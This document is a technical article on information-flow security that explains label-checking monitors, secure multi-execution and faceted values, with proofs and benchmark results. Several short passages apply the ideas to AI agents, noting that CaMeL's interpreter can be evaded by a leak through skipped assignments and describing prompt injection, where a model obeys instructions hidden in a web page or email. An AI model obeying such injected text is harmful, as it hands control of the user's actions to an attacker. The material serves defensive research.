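# Secure multi-execution and faceted values: enforcing information-flow security without stopping the program

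## Why label-checking monitors stop programs that leak nothing

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that deals with what a program does with data after receiving it. The more familiar access control determines who may open a file or query a database, but a program allowed to read a bank balance can still put that balance, or a hint about it, into an email. Information-flow control follows the data through the program and aims to keep secret inputs from affecting anything an outsider can observe. Researchers have applied it to JavaScript in web browsers, where code from many sources runs on one page, and more recently to AI agents, which read text from strangers and then act with their user's authority.

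Most information-flow tools attach labels to data and check them. Some do this before the program runs. A label-checking monitor does it at runtime, tracking labels through a single execution and stopping that execution when a forbidden flow looks possible. Secure multi-execution and faceted values instead compute what each observer may see, the first by running the program several times and the second by letting one variable hold several values. The case for them starts with the fact that a monitor strict enough to catch every leak also stops some programs that leak nothing, as five lines of code can show.

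### Security levels

A security level, or label, specifies who may learn a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two levels, L (low, or public) and H (high, or secret), ordered L ⊑ H, which reads "L may flow to H". Public data may flow to secret places, but not the reverse. When a computation combines several pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest level to which all of them may flow. For example, the sum of a public number and a secret number is secret.

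Real systems hold secrets for more than one party, or "principal". In *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, Algehed and Flanagan (2020) therefore use sets of principals as levels. Alice's private data has the level {Alice}, Bob's has {Bob}, a figure computed from both has {Alice, Bob}, and public data has the empty set. Data may flow from one level to another if the first set is contained in the second. Some levels are unrelated, such as {Alice} and {Bob}, and data may not flow between them in either direction. The number of levels also grows quickly, because n principals give 2ⁿ sets, or 1,024 for ten principals.

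### Noninterference

The property that information-flow control tries to secure is noninterference: inputs that an observer may not see make no difference to the outputs that this observer sees. To state it exactly, Algehed and Flanagan treat a program's input and output as sets of labelled items. The projection of an input x to a level ℓ keeps the items visible at that level and drops the rest:

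x↓ℓ = { items of x whose label may flow to ℓ }

If x contains a public name and a secret balance, then x↓L contains only the name, while x↓H is all of x. A program p is noninterfering if, for every level ℓ and every two inputs x and y,

x↓ℓ = y↓ℓ implies p(x)↓ℓ = p(y)↓ℓ,

provided that p finishes on both inputs. (The proviso leaves room for a program to leak by failing to finish, which is a subject for the section on termination.)

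Three small programs from Algehed and Flanagan illustrate the definition of noninterference. The first outputs a public 1 if a secret 1 is among its inputs and a public 0 otherwise, which is a leak. The second counts Alice's items and Bob's items and labels the total {Alice, Bob, Charlie}. It is noninterfering, since a label stricter than necessary does not cause a leak. The third counts all its inputs and labels the count with the join of their labels. It leaks because the choice of label depends on a secret, even though the label is correct for the data in each run. Given no input, it outputs a public 0, but given one secret item, it outputs a secret 1, so a public observer sees a number only in the first case.

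Noninterference is also a property of pairs of runs, because it depends on whether the output would have been the same with a different secret. A monitor observes only one run, so it cannot determine from that run whether the program satisfies noninterference.

### A leak that relabelling misses

Secret data can flow into public data in two ways, and Russo and Sabelfeld's *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* gives the standard example of each. An explicit flow is an assignment that copies a secret variable into a public one. An implicit flow goes through the program's control structure. For example, "if secret then public := 1" does not copy the secret, but the value of the public variable afterwards depends on it.

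Monitors handle implicit flows with a program-counter label, which records the security level of the conditions that led to the current instruction. Inside a branch on a secret condition, this label is H, and the monitor treats whatever happens there as secret. It would block a program that sends a public email if the balance exceeds 500, because the balance is secret.

Program A gets the same message out indirectly. The balance is secret, the limit of 500 is public, and anyone may see the email.

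```
1  tmp  = true
2  rich = true
3  if balance > 500:  tmp  = false
4  if tmp:            rich = false
5  if rich:           send public email
```

Take a monitor with the rule that suggests itself first: when the program assigns to a variable, relabel the variable with the join of the labels of the assigned data and the program counter. The monitor touches no variable that the program does not assign. Two balances then give these runs:

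| Line | Balance 900 | Balance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | tmp and rich are true, both public | tmp and rich are true, both public |
| 3 | condition holds; tmp becomes false and secret | condition fails; tmp stays true and public |
| 4 | tmp is false, so rich stays true and public | tmp is true and public; rich becomes false and stays public |
| 5 | rich is true and public; the email goes out | rich is false; no email |

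The email goes out exactly when the balance exceeds 500, and neither run contains a step that the monitor could reject. The leak begins on line 3 when the balance is 100. The variable tmp is still true because the balance is low, so it now carries information about the balance, but its label stayed public because line 3 assigned nothing. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call such a variable partially leaked because its label is private in one run and public in another. Line 4 branches on tmp and completes the leak.

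Program A comes from *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which traces the trick to a 1974 paper by J. S. Fenton and notes that others rediscovered it decades later. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL, a well-known defence for AI agents, is vulnerable to the trick because its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes.

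### The repair, and what it breaks

The usual fix forbids the assignment that creates the partial leak. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, a program may assign to a variable only if the program-counter label may flow to the variable's current label. An assignment to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret fails this test, and the monitor stops the run. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) presented such a check as a way to guarantee noninterference at runtime without analyzing the code beforehand.

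Program A now stops on line 3 if the balance is 900 and runs to the end if it is 100. It sends no email in either case, so an observer can notice only whether the run finished.

The same rule works for state other than variables. Garby and colleagues apply it to an agent's conversation with a language model, which they treat as labelled memory. In their example, the program first sends the model an instruction to remember that x is false, then sends an instruction to set x to true only if a secret is true. The second message would write to a public conversation under a secret condition, so the interpreter halts with an error.

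Program B differs from Program A only in its last line:

```
1  tmp  = true
2  rich = true
3  if balance > 500:  tmp  = false
4  if tmp:            rich = false
5  print "done"
```

Program B prints "done" whatever the balance is. The variables tmp and rich depend on the secret, but nobody outside sees them, so the program is noninterfering. The repaired monitor nevertheless stops it on line 3 when the balance is 900, so "done" never appears. The monitor applies its rule at the assignment, when it cannot determine whether the rest of the program will let the variable affect what an outsider sees.

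In *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow*, Austin and Flanagan call such a stop a "mechanism failure" to distinguish it from a real violation of the security policy. It may be worse than a nuisance for the user, because the program works on small balances but stops on large ones, and the error points to a line with nothing wrong in it.

Programs A and B correspond to two separate requirements for an enforcement mechanism. E[p] denotes the program p running under a mechanism E.

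- **Soundness:** for every program p, E[p] is noninterfering.
- **Transparency:** for every noninterfering program p and every input x, E[p](x) = p(x).

Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve alone, because a mechanism that suppresses all output is sound and one that never intervenes is transparent. Program A shows that the relabelling monitor is unsound. No-sensitive-upgrade is sound under a definition of noninterference that ignores whether a run finishes, but Program B shows that it is not transparent.

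### How far a better monitor can go

Austin and Flanagan tried to loosen the rule themselves. Their permissive-upgrade monitor allows the assignment on line 3 but gives tmp a third label, P, for "partially leaked". It stops the run only if the program later uses the variable in a way that could leak information, such as branching on it. This allows some more programs to finish, including one that overwrites the tainted variable with a constant before using it. Austin and Flanagan prove that the new monitor never stops a run that the old one would have allowed. Program B now stops at line 4 instead of line 3, because line 4 branches on tmp.

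A programmer can keep this monitor from stopping Program B by adding an annotation to line 4 that raises tmp to secret whichever way line 3 went. Austin and Flanagan propose to infer such annotations automatically, by first releasing a version of the software that the monitor never stops and that records where annotations are missing. This version gives no security guarantee, and the monitor may still stop some runs later.

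Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no purely dynamic monitor can be sound and also run, unaltered, every program that a type system by Hunt and Sands accepts. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions depend neither on code further ahead nor on code in branches that the run does not take. The type system checks a program before execution and allows a variable's label to change as the program proceeds.

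The proof is short, and it carries over to Program A. Make two variants of the program:

- A₁ lacks the assignment on line 4. Then rich is always true, and the email always goes out.
- A₂ lacks the assignment on line 3. Then tmp is always true, rich always ends up false, and no email ever goes out.

Neither variant leaks, and the type system accepts both, but a sound monitor that ignores skipped code must stop A₁ or A₂ on some input. Suppose it stopped neither. With a balance of 900, Program A differs from A₁ only in an assignment that the run skips, so the monitor would have to treat them alike and let Program A send the email. With a balance of 100, Program A differs from A₂ only in skipped code, so the monitor would have to let Program A finish without sending an email. Program A would then leak, so the monitor would not be sound.

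A monitor can get around the theorem by looking at the skipped code. When a program branches on a secret, the hybrid monitors that Russo and Sabelfeld describe quickly scan the branch not taken and also mark as secret every variable it could have assigned. This works well on the running examples. Both tmp and rich end up secret in every run, so Program A stops only when it tries to send the email, and Program B prints "done".

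| Monitor | Program A, balance 900 | Program B, balance 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling only | sends the email, and so leaks | prints "done" |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | stops on line 3 | stops on line 3 |
| Permissive-upgrade | stops on line 4 | stops on line 4 |
| Hybrid | stops on line 5, at the email | prints "done" |

Hybrid monitors are still not transparent. For example, a program might set x to 1 if the balance exceeds 500, set x to 1 otherwise, and then print x. It always prints 1, but the monitor labels x secret because both assignments happen under a secret condition, and so blocks the output. The scan also needs the code in advance. Russo and Sabelfeld concede that it becomes harder in languages with references, where it is less obvious which memory an assignment will change.

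Algehed and Flanagan conclude that no mechanism can detect interference exactly, either before a program runs or while it runs. Mechanisms that aim at transparency therefore change how the program executes. Secure multi-execution and faceted values do this by computing the public result separately from the secret one.

The practical effect of false stops depends on the code. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, ran 56 programs with known security problems under several kinds of tracking and counted the places in the code where each monitor would have halted. On average, no-sensitive-upgrade raised 5.46 times as many alarms as permissive-upgrade, and most of the permissive-upgrade alarms were false.

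Staicu and colleagues also found that leaks through skipped assignments, the kind Program A uses, occurred in only five of the programs, and they could detect every known vulnerability without tracking such leaks. A less strict monitor may therefore be the sensible choice for honest code with ordinary bugs. The study is much weaker evidence about hostile code, because the researchers picked programs with known problems, did not claim that they were representative, and expect attackers to turn to leaks through skipped assignments once defences block the easier ones.

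### From secrecy to integrity

The definitions also work if H means "untrusted" and L means "trusted". The order L ⊑ H then lets trusted data flow into untrusted places and forbids the reverse. Noninterference requires that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted outputs, which is a form of integrity. In Program A, let line 3 test text that an attacker wrote on a web page, and let line 5 make a payment that only trusted data should decide. Under the relabelling monitor, the attacker controls the payment, although rich still has the label "trusted" when line 5 tests it. Russo and Sabelfeld found a hole of this sort in a published scheme for tracking integrity. Program B becomes an agent that the monitor halts even though the attacker's text could not have changed anything the agent did. A system can also track secrecy and integrity together, as Garby and colleagues do with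 four labels, one for each subset of {untrusted, secret}. Integrity matters most for the agent designs in later sections, because their main threat is prompt injection, in which a language model reads a web page or an email as data and then obeys an instruction hidden in it.

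## Secure multi-execution: one run per security level

Secure multi-execution (SME) runs the program once for each security level, whereas a label-checking monitor follows a single execution. Each run receives only the inputs that may flow to its level, with a fixed default value in place of the others, and emits only the outputs at its own level. With two levels, the low run computes all public outputs using the default value in place of the secret, and the high run computes the remaining outputs using the real secret.

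Devriese and Piessens named the technique in their 2010 paper, *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, and were the first to prove it sound and transparent. In *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation*, Barthe, Crespo and colleagues credit two other teams with developing the idea independently. One of those teams ran a secret and a public copy of each process, an approach it called "shadow executions".

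A Linux system called TightLip also runs a second copy of a process, with the confidential data removed from its files, but only to detect leaks. It compares the system calls of the two copies and treats any difference as a sign of a leak. The original process still produces all the output, and Devriese and Piessens point out that the comparison means little after the first difference. TightLip then has to resort to crude measures such as killing the process. SME doesn't need to compare the copies, because the public output always comes from the one that never had the secret.

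### The rules for inputs and outputs

SME needs a security level for each channel through which the program exchanges data with the outside world, such as a file, a text box or a network connection. It puts no labels on variables. Each run has its own memory, and the mechanism intervenes only when a run tries to use a channel. These are the rules for the run at level ℓ:

| The program tries to ... | The run at level ℓ ... |
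|---|---|
| write to a channel at level ℓ | performs the output |
| write to any other channel | skips the output and continues |
| read from a channel at level ℓ | reads the next item, which becomes available to higher runs |
| read from a channel at a lower level | reuses the item that the lower run read, and waits for it if necessary |
| read from a channel whose level may not flow to ℓ | receives the default value and leaves the channel alone |

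Devriese and Piessens give the example of a malicious script in a webmail page. The script reads the text of the user's email, checks whether it contains "abc", and puts both the text and the result of the check into the web address of an image. Normally, the browser then requests the image, which sends the email to the owner of the image server. Under secure multi-execution, the email text is a high input and the image request is a low output. The high run builds an address from the real text but skips the request, while the low run makes the request with an address built from JavaScript's "undefined" value.

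In practice, the default should be a value the program can handle. A literal "undefined" would crash this script, because JavaScript raises an error when code searches an undefined value as if it were text, and the low run would then request no image. That is just as secure, but an empty string would keep the script working.

Reusing inputs prevents side effects from happening twice. If a program opens a dialog that asks "Are you sure?" and both runs opened it, the user would have to answer twice and might answer differently. When the answer is public, SME lets only the low run open the dialog, and the high run reuses the stored answer. The runs match their inputs by position, so the high run's third read from a channel returns the third item that the low run read from it. If the high run reaches a read first, it waits in a queue until the low run catches up. Devriese and Piessens treat an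 operation as this kind of input if it both acts on the outside world and returns a result, as a network request with a reply does.

A high run can wait forever for a public input that the low run never requests. For example, suppose a program reads a secret and opens a public dialog only if the secret differs from the default. The low run receives the default value, so it never opens the dialog, and a high run with any other secret waits forever for the answer. In a normal execution this program leaks information because the dialog's appearance depends on the secret, but under SME the dialog never appears.

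For the most part, the runs can take turns in any order. A high run must sometimes wait for a low one, as in the dialog example, but a low run should never wait for a high one, because the delay could reveal secret information. The simplest schedule finishes the low run before starting the next one up. Devriese and Piessens prove soundness for a scheduler that always advances the lowest run that can proceed. For that scheduler, the theorem also covers the timing of public outputs, which a later section discusses. They expected the same result to hold for runs in parallel on separate processor cores, but did not prove it.

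These guarantees depend on the levels assigned to the channels. If the high run saves the balance to a private file, and the low run can read the same file through a channel marked public, the low run receives the secret as a public input. Devriese and Piessens therefore require that an input or output affect later inputs only on channels whose level is at least as high as its own.

### Programs A and B under SME

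Under the relabelling monitor, Program A sent its public email exactly when the secret balance exceeded 500. Under SME, only the low run can send the email, and the low run has a default in place of the balance. Two choices of default give these low runs:

| Line | Low run, default 0 | Low run, default 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | tmp and rich are true | tmp and rich are true |
| 3 | condition fails; tmp stays true | condition holds; tmp becomes false |
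| 4 | tmp is true, so rich becomes false | tmp is false, so rich stays true |
| 5 | no email | the email goes out |

Only the high run uses the real balance. If the balance is 900, the high run reaches line 5 but skips sending the email, because the email is a public output. If the balance is 100, the high run never reaches line 5. Whether the email is sent therefore depends only on the default balance used in the low run. With a default of 0 it is never sent, and with a default of 1000 it is always sent. An outsider could predict the result by running Program A with the default, and so learns nothing about the real balance.

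This argument works for any default that does not depend on the secret. For example, an administrator who used yesterday's balance as a realistic default would leak that balance.

The default cannot leak the secret, but it determines what a leaking program does. Program A was supposed to send an email to rich customers only. A default of 0 gives the intended result for a balance of 100 and the wrong one for 900, and a default of 1000 does the reverse. No constant is right for both balances, because sending the public email correctly in both cases would reveal which side of 500 the balance is on. The program also finishes normally, so its user may not notice the change, whereas a monitor that stops the program makes the problem visible. Devriese and Piessens suggest that an implementation could compare the public outputs that the high run skipped with those that the low run produced, and warn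 the user if they differ.

Program B, which should print "done" whatever the balance is, runs unchanged. The low run prints "done" with either default, and the high run skips the line, so the word appears once, as in a normal execution. SME also handles the program that the hybrid monitors could not, which sets x to 1 in both branches of a secret condition. Whichever branch the low run takes, it prints 1.

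SME thus does what Russo and Sabelfeld proved impossible for a purely dynamic monitor. When the balance is 900, such a monitor has to treat Program A the same as A₁, a variant without the assignment on line 4. SME with a default of 0 can treat them differently because the low run executes the assignment that the high run skips. The low run of Program A therefore sends no email, while the low run of A₁ correctly sends one, as A₁ always does.

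In the integrity version of Program A, text from a web page could trigger a payment. Under secure multi-execution, the run that controls the payment receives fixed text instead of the page's text, so an attacker who edits the page can neither cause nor prevent the payment.

### The formula and two short proofs

For programs that take all their input at the start and deliver all their output at the end, Algehed and Flanagan reduce SME to one line. Besides the projection x↓ℓ, they use a narrower selection, x@ℓ, which keeps only the items whose label is exactly ℓ. With 𝓛 for the set of all levels, the program p under multi-execution is

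ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ | ℓ ∈ 𝓛 }.

For every level ℓ, secure multi-execution runs p on the part of the input visible at ℓ and keeps only the outputs labelled ℓ. The result is the union of these outputs. With two levels, this is p(x↓L)@L ∪ p(x)@H, since everything is visible at H. The formula contains no default value because a hidden input is missing from the set, and its absence serves as the default.

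A noninterfering program from Algehed and Flanagan's *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) illustrates the formula. For each level, the program counts the input items visible at that level and outputs the count there. If the input has one public and one secret item, the program outputs a public 1 and a secret 2. Under the formula, the low run receives only the public item, so it outputs a public 1 and an incorrect secret 1. The selection keeps the public 1 and discards the secret 1. The high run outputs a public 1 and a secret 2, and the selection keeps only the secret 2. The union of the kept outputs is the same as the original program's output.

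The result is different for a leaking program, such as the earlier one that counts all its inputs and labels the count with the join of their labels. Given one secret item, that program normally outputs only a secret 1. Under the formula, the low run receives no items and contributes a public 0, and the high run contributes a secret 1. A public observer now sees a 0 whether or not the secret item exists, so the leak is gone.

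The proofs of soundness and transparency are short if p always terminates, so that every run delivers an output.

**Soundness.** Let x and y be inputs that look the same at level ℓ, so x↓ℓ = y↓ℓ. Take any level j with j ⊑ ℓ. Everything visible at j is also visible at ℓ, so x↓j = y↓j. Outputs labelled j come only from the run at level j, and therefore

ME[p](x)@j = p(x↓j)@j = p(y↓j)@j = ME[p](y)@j.

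The outputs visible at ℓ are exactly those with such a label j, so ME[p](x)↓ℓ = ME[p](y)↓ℓ.

**Transparency.** Let p be noninterfering, and take any input x and level ℓ. The inputs x and x↓ℓ look the same at ℓ, because projecting a second time removes nothing more. By noninterference, p(x)↓ℓ = p(x↓ℓ)↓ℓ. The two sides then also agree on the items labelled exactly ℓ, so

p(x)@ℓ = p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ = ME[p](x)@ℓ.

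This holds at every level, so ME[p](x) = p(x).

The soundness proof assumes nothing about what p does, so it also applies to code written by an attacker. The transparency proof assumes that p is noninterfering, but nobody has to check this, because SME treats all programs the same way and preserves the behavior of the noninterfering ones.

Neither proof depends on how p works internally. The formula only gives p inputs and collects its outputs, which makes SME a form of black-box enforcement. Algehed and Flanagan note that it could therefore secure old or third-party software in any programming language, without the source code.

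Devriese and Piessens have to do more work because their programs read inputs and write outputs as they run. They prove both properties for a small language with assignments, branches, loops, inputs and outputs. Their main lemma is that the run at level ℓ behaves exactly like a normal execution in which every input that may not flow to ℓ has the default value. To prove transparency, they must also show that no run of a noninterfering program waits forever for a lower one. Their definition of noninterference helps because it requires that secrets do not affect how many items the program reads from each public channel. For example, if the high run reads a third public item, so does the low run.

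Their transparency theorem applies to each run that terminates normally, provided that secrets do not affect whether the program terminates. The theorem does not guarantee the relative order of writes at different levels, and *Faceted Secure Multi Execution* (Schmitz, Algehed and colleagues, 2018) mentions that SME may change it. For instance, a schedule that finishes the low run first delivers all public outputs before any secret one.

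### What the first experiments measured

The obvious objection to SME is that running a program twice should take twice the time or twice the memory. Devriese and Piessens tested this with SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. They created one instance of the engine for each of two security levels and replaced the input and output functions with versions that follow the SME rules. This did not require changing the engine itself. Each real input or output included a 10-millisecond pause to imitate a slow disk or network.

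Devriese and Piessens tested SME on the seven benchmarks that Google used for its own JavaScript engine, including encryption, ray tracing and text matching, and on an eighth that they wrote to do a lot of input and output. They compared a normal single execution with two kinds of SME. Serial SME finished the low run before starting the high run, while parallel SME ran both at once with priority for the low run. The computer had two cores and 2 GB of memory.

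| | Running time compared with normal | Memory compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Serial SME | at least doubled, except in the input/output benchmark | little change |
| Parallel SME | 2% to 25% more, but less than normal in the input/output benchmark | 50% to 100% more |

In the serial version, the low run frees its memory before the high run begins. In the parallel version, both runs hold their memory at the same time, but each runs on its own core.

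The speed-up in the eighth benchmark surprised Devriese and Piessens. In Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Secure Multi-Execution*, a talk on the same work, they trace it to the pauses. The program performs four operations in each round, and a normal execution has to wait for all four of them. Under SME, each run waits for only two:

| Operation | Normal execution | Low run | High run |
|---|---|---|---|
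| Read secret input | 10 ms | default, no pause | 10 ms |
| Read public input | 10 ms | 10 ms | reuses the item, no pause |
| Write public output | 10 ms | 10 ms | skips |
| Write secret output | 10 ms | skips | 10 ms |

The program goes through ten such rounds, so a normal execution spends 400 milliseconds waiting, and each of the two SME runs spends 200. The two waits overlap if the runs execute in parallel, but even in series they total only the 400 milliseconds of a normal execution, which explains why serial SME slowed this benchmark only a little.

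Devriese and Piessens describe the effect as automatic parallelization, which relies on the program being noninterfering. Their benchmark, however, is not noninterfering, because its public output contains the secret input. Under SME it prints the default value in place of the secret, so it does not do quite the same job as the normal version. The timing comparison should still hold, because the pauses do not depend on the values. Real programs would gain less, as Devriese and Piessens also say, because they spend a smaller share of their time on slow operations at different levels.

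The experiments show that SME with two levels was practical on an ordinary laptop of the time if one core would otherwise have been idle, although total computation still roughly doubled. They do not show how SME would perform with more levels than cores.

The experiments also used a model browser without real web pages. Devriese and Piessens sketched what a real browser would need but left the details to further research. Events such as key presses would become inputs with a level, so a secret key press would reach only the high run. Each run would probably have its own copy of the page, and the copy for a low run could leave out or replace the confidential parts. Changes to the page that cause network traffic, such as a new image address, would still have to follow the rules for channels.

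### Building the runs into the program

Most early versions of SME required a modified operating system, browser or JavaScript engine. That is a serious obstacle on the web, because a website's owner cannot replace its visitors' browsers. In 2012, Barthe and colleagues got the same effect by rewriting the program, so a website can send the rewritten script to an unmodified browser.

The transformation makes one copy of the program for each level and joins the copies end to end, from the lowest level to the highest. Each copy has its own variables, so that x becomes x_L in the low copy and x_H in the high copy. An output stays in the copy for its own level and becomes an empty instruction in the others. An input becomes a default value in every copy that may not receive it. With the reading of the balance written out, and 0 as the default, Program A turns into this:

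```
balance_L = 0
tmp_L  = true
rich_L = true
if balance_L > 500:  tmp_L  = false
if tmp_L:            rich_L = false
if rich_L:           send public email

balance_H = read balance
tmp_H  = true
rich_H = true
if balance_H > 500:  tmp_H  = false
if tmp_H:            rich_H = false
if rich_H:           do nothing
```

The email depends only on variables that end in L, and the real balance reaches only variables that end in H. The separation that SME enforces at runtime is now visible in the program's text.

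Inputs that several copies use need some bookkeeping, which Program A does not require. The low copy appends each public item it reads to a list. The high copy reads the items from that list, using a counter to track its position. The list serves the same purpose as the stored inputs in the original mechanism, and the high copy does not need to wait because the low copy has already finished.

Barthe and colleagues wanted to handle advertisements, which often load more code while they run. Their example script reads public keywords and a secret password from the page, sends both to an advertising server, and executes whatever code the server sends back. In the transformed version, the low copy sends the real keywords with a default password and stores the reply in a list. The high copy reads the reply from that list without contacting the server. Each copy transforms the reply for its own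 level just before executing it, because the reply may be malicious and does not exist until the server sends it. A malicious reply can read the real password only in the high copy, where it cannot send anything to the server.

Barthe and colleagues prove that, whenever the transformed program terminates, SME on the original program gives the same outputs. The converse holds if the original program is noninterfering. They outline the proof in an extended version of the paper and checked it with the proof assistant Agda. The proof shows that the two executions match after every step. The outputs so far are equal, and each variable x_L or x_H holds the value that x has in the corresponding run. The converse requires noninterference because of programs like the one with the secret-dependent dialog. SME leaves the high run of that program in a queue, but copies that run one after another have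 no queue, and the high copy would try to read an item that its list does not contain. A second version of the transformation turns the copies into parallel threads that can wait for each other. For this version, the converse holds without requiring noninterference, as long as both systems schedule their runs in the same order.

The evidence that this works in practice is weaker than the proof. Barthe and colleagues built prototypes for a small part of Python and a larger part of JavaScript, and tried them on small test cases. They published no speed measurements, but expected the overhead to be the same as for SME. The JavaScript prototype could read a web page but not change it, and did not support events.

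The prototype also had to handle a problem that does not arise in the small language used for the proof. A JavaScript program can store a function under a new name, so a tool that rewrites the code cannot always find where input and output happen. The prototype therefore wraps the input and output functions and uses Caja, a Google tool, to ensure that the script can reach only the wrapped versions. Code that arrives at runtime must pass through a remote Caja service before it can run, which Barthe and colleagues admit is inefficient.

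The transformation does not reduce repeated work. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a secret, evaluates a slow condition that does not depend on the secret, and writes to a public file if the condition holds. SME evaluates the condition in both runs, although the result must be the same. Devriese and Piessens had suggested removing from each run the code that its own inputs and outputs do not need, but this would not help here if the high run also used the condition for one of its own outputs. To avoid the duplicate evaluation, a system has to track which values differ between the runs.

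## Faceted values: one run with a view for each observer

Faceted values let a single run track which data differ between observers. A variable that depends on a secret holds one value for observers who are allowed to know the secret and another for everyone else, while all other variables hold a single value. The program repeats work only where it uses a variable with more than one value, so it evaluates a slow condition that involves no secret just once. Austin and Flanagan introduced this mechanism in 2012, modeling it on SME.

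### Values with facets

A faceted value ⟨k ? a : b⟩ consists of a label k and two facets. Observers cleared for k see the private facet a, and everyone else sees the public facet b. A public value such as 42 needs no facets, but if 42 is secret, it is written ⟨k ? 42 : ⊥⟩. Here ⊥ means roughly "undefined" and serves the same purpose as the default input in SME. A programmer can instead choose a more useful public facet, such as 0.

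In the simplest setting, each label stands for one principal, such as Alice, and an observer's view is the set of principals whose private data the observer may read. Arithmetic works on each facet separately, so adding numbers with different labels gives a nested value:

⟨Alice ? 2 : 0⟩ + ⟨Bob ? 1 : 0⟩ = ⟨Alice ? ⟨Bob ? 3 : 2⟩ : ⟨Bob ? 1 : 0⟩⟩

An observer cleared for both principals sees 3, one cleared only for Bob sees 1, and the public sees 0. A nested value is a tree with a label at each fork and a plain value at each leaf. Careless nesting can produce facets that no observer sees, such as the 0 in ⟨k ? ⟨k ? 1 : 0⟩ : 2⟩. Austin and Flanagan avoid this by putting the labels in a fixed order and using each label at most once on any path through the tree, which reduces the example to ⟨k ? 1 : 2⟩.

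Functions can have facets too. The call ⟨k ? f : g⟩(4) runs both functions and returns ⟨k ? f(4) : g(4)⟩. Since calling ⊥ returns ⊥, a call to a private function gives a private result. An ordinary function called with a faceted argument runs once, and execution splits only at steps that need a plain value.

### Branches, assignments and outputs

If a condition is faceted, the program may have to run both branches. For "if ⟨k ? true : false⟩ then e₁ else e₂", the system runs e₁ for observers cleared for k, then e₂ for everyone else. It joins the two results into a faceted value and continues as one run. Execution is split only during the conditional, whereas SME keeps its runs separate from start to finish.

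Both sides of a split use the same memory, so the system has to prevent each side from changing what the other side's observers see. It does this with a set of branches called pc, after the program counter. The set contains k while the private side of a split on k is running, and ¬k while the public side is running. If the program reaches another condition with label k during the split, the system follows only the side it is already on.

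An assignment takes effect only for observers who match every branch in pc. Austin and Flanagan write the stored value as ⟨⟨pc ? new : old⟩⟩ and define it in three cases:

- ⟨⟨∅ ? new : old⟩⟩ = new
- ⟨⟨{k} ∪ rest ? new : old⟩⟩ = ⟨k ? ⟨⟨rest ? new : old⟩⟩ : old⟩
- ⟨⟨{¬k} ∪ rest ? new : old⟩⟩ = ⟨k ? old : ⟨⟨rest ? new : old⟩⟩⟩

Suppose a variable holds 3 and the program assigns 7 to it while pc is {Alice, ¬Bob}. The variable becomes ⟨Alice ? ⟨Bob ? 3 : 7⟩ : 3⟩, so only an observer cleared for Alice but not for Bob sees the 7.

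Files and networks cannot store facets, so each output channel has a fixed view. The system performs a write only if pc matches that view, meaning the view contains every k in pc and no k for which pc contains ¬k. It then writes the facet for that view. If a program writes ⟨k ? "a" : "b"⟩ outside any split, a channel cleared for k receives "a" and a public channel receives "b". Inputs work similarly. If both sides of a split try to read a file, only the side that matches the file's view reads it, and the other receives ⊥.

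### Programs A and B with facets

Program A sends a public email if the secret balance exceeds 500. Let the balance be ⟨secret ? 900 : 0⟩, with the word "secret" as the label. The comparison on line 3 then gives ⟨secret ? true : false⟩, and the run continues like this:

| Line | What happens | tmp | rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ordinary assignments | true | true |
| 3 | only the private side sets tmp to false | ⟨secret ? false : true⟩ | true |
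| 4 | only the public side sets rich to false | ⟨secret ? false : true⟩ | ⟨secret ? true : false⟩ |
| 5 | only the private side reaches the email, and the system skips it | ⟨secret ? false : true⟩ | ⟨secret ? true : false⟩ |

The system skips the email on line 5 because pc contains "secret" and the email channel is public. With a balance of 100 and the same public facet, the comparison is false in both facets. Line 3 then changes nothing, line 4 sets rich to false for everyone, and no email goes out. The public therefore sees the same result for both balances. As with the default in SME, a public facet of 1000 would make the program send the email whatever the secret balance.

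Observers cleared for the secret still get the right answer, because rich is true in their view exactly when the balance exceeds 500. In 1974, Fenton had instead proposed ignoring assignments to public variables inside secret branches. Austin, Knowles and Flanagan point out in *Typed Faceted Values for Secure Information Flow in Haskell* that this prevents the leak but can make the program's results wrong. In Program A, a monitor using Fenton's approach would ignore line 3, so rich would be false even for a balance of 900.

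Program B runs the same four lines and then prints "done" on line 5. Both splits are over by then, so pc is empty and the program prints the word once. The variables tmp and rich still have two facets each, but this does not affect the output. Faceted evaluation also handles the program that the hybrid monitors stopped, which sets x to 1 on both sides of a secret condition. In that program, x becomes ⟨secret ? 1 : 1⟩, and the public channel receives 1.

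Austin and Flanagan also use facets to explain why the older monitors either leaked or stopped. The difference lies in what each one records about tmp on line 3 when the balance is 900:

| Mechanism | Value of tmp after line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling only | ⟨secret ? false : ⊥⟩ | the public value "true" is gone, and the program leaks |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | none | the monitor stops the run |
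| Permissive-upgrade | ⟨secret ? false : unknown⟩ | the monitor stops on line 4, where it needs the unknown value |
| Faceted evaluation | ⟨secret ? false : true⟩ | the run continues |

The no-sensitive-upgrade monitor stops a program exactly where faceted evaluation would have to store a public facet other than ⊥. Austin and Flanagan prove that whenever a run finishes under either this monitor or the permissive-upgrade monitor, faceted evaluation gives the same result. The proof covers programs with one principal and no input or output during the run.

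### The projection theorem

The main theorem about faceted evaluation relates a faceted run to ordinary runs. For a view L, the projection L(V) is the plain value that an observer with this view sees in V:

L(⟨k ? a : b⟩) = L(a) if k is in L, and L(b) otherwise.

The projection L(Σ) of a memory Σ applies this rule to every variable. The projection L(e) of a program e applies it to every faceted expression in the code and removes reads and writes on files that belong to other views. The theorem can then be stated as follows:

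**Projection.** If the faceted run of e from memory Σ ends with memory Σ′ and result V, then for every view L, the ordinary run of L(e) from L(Σ) ends with L(Σ′) and L(V).

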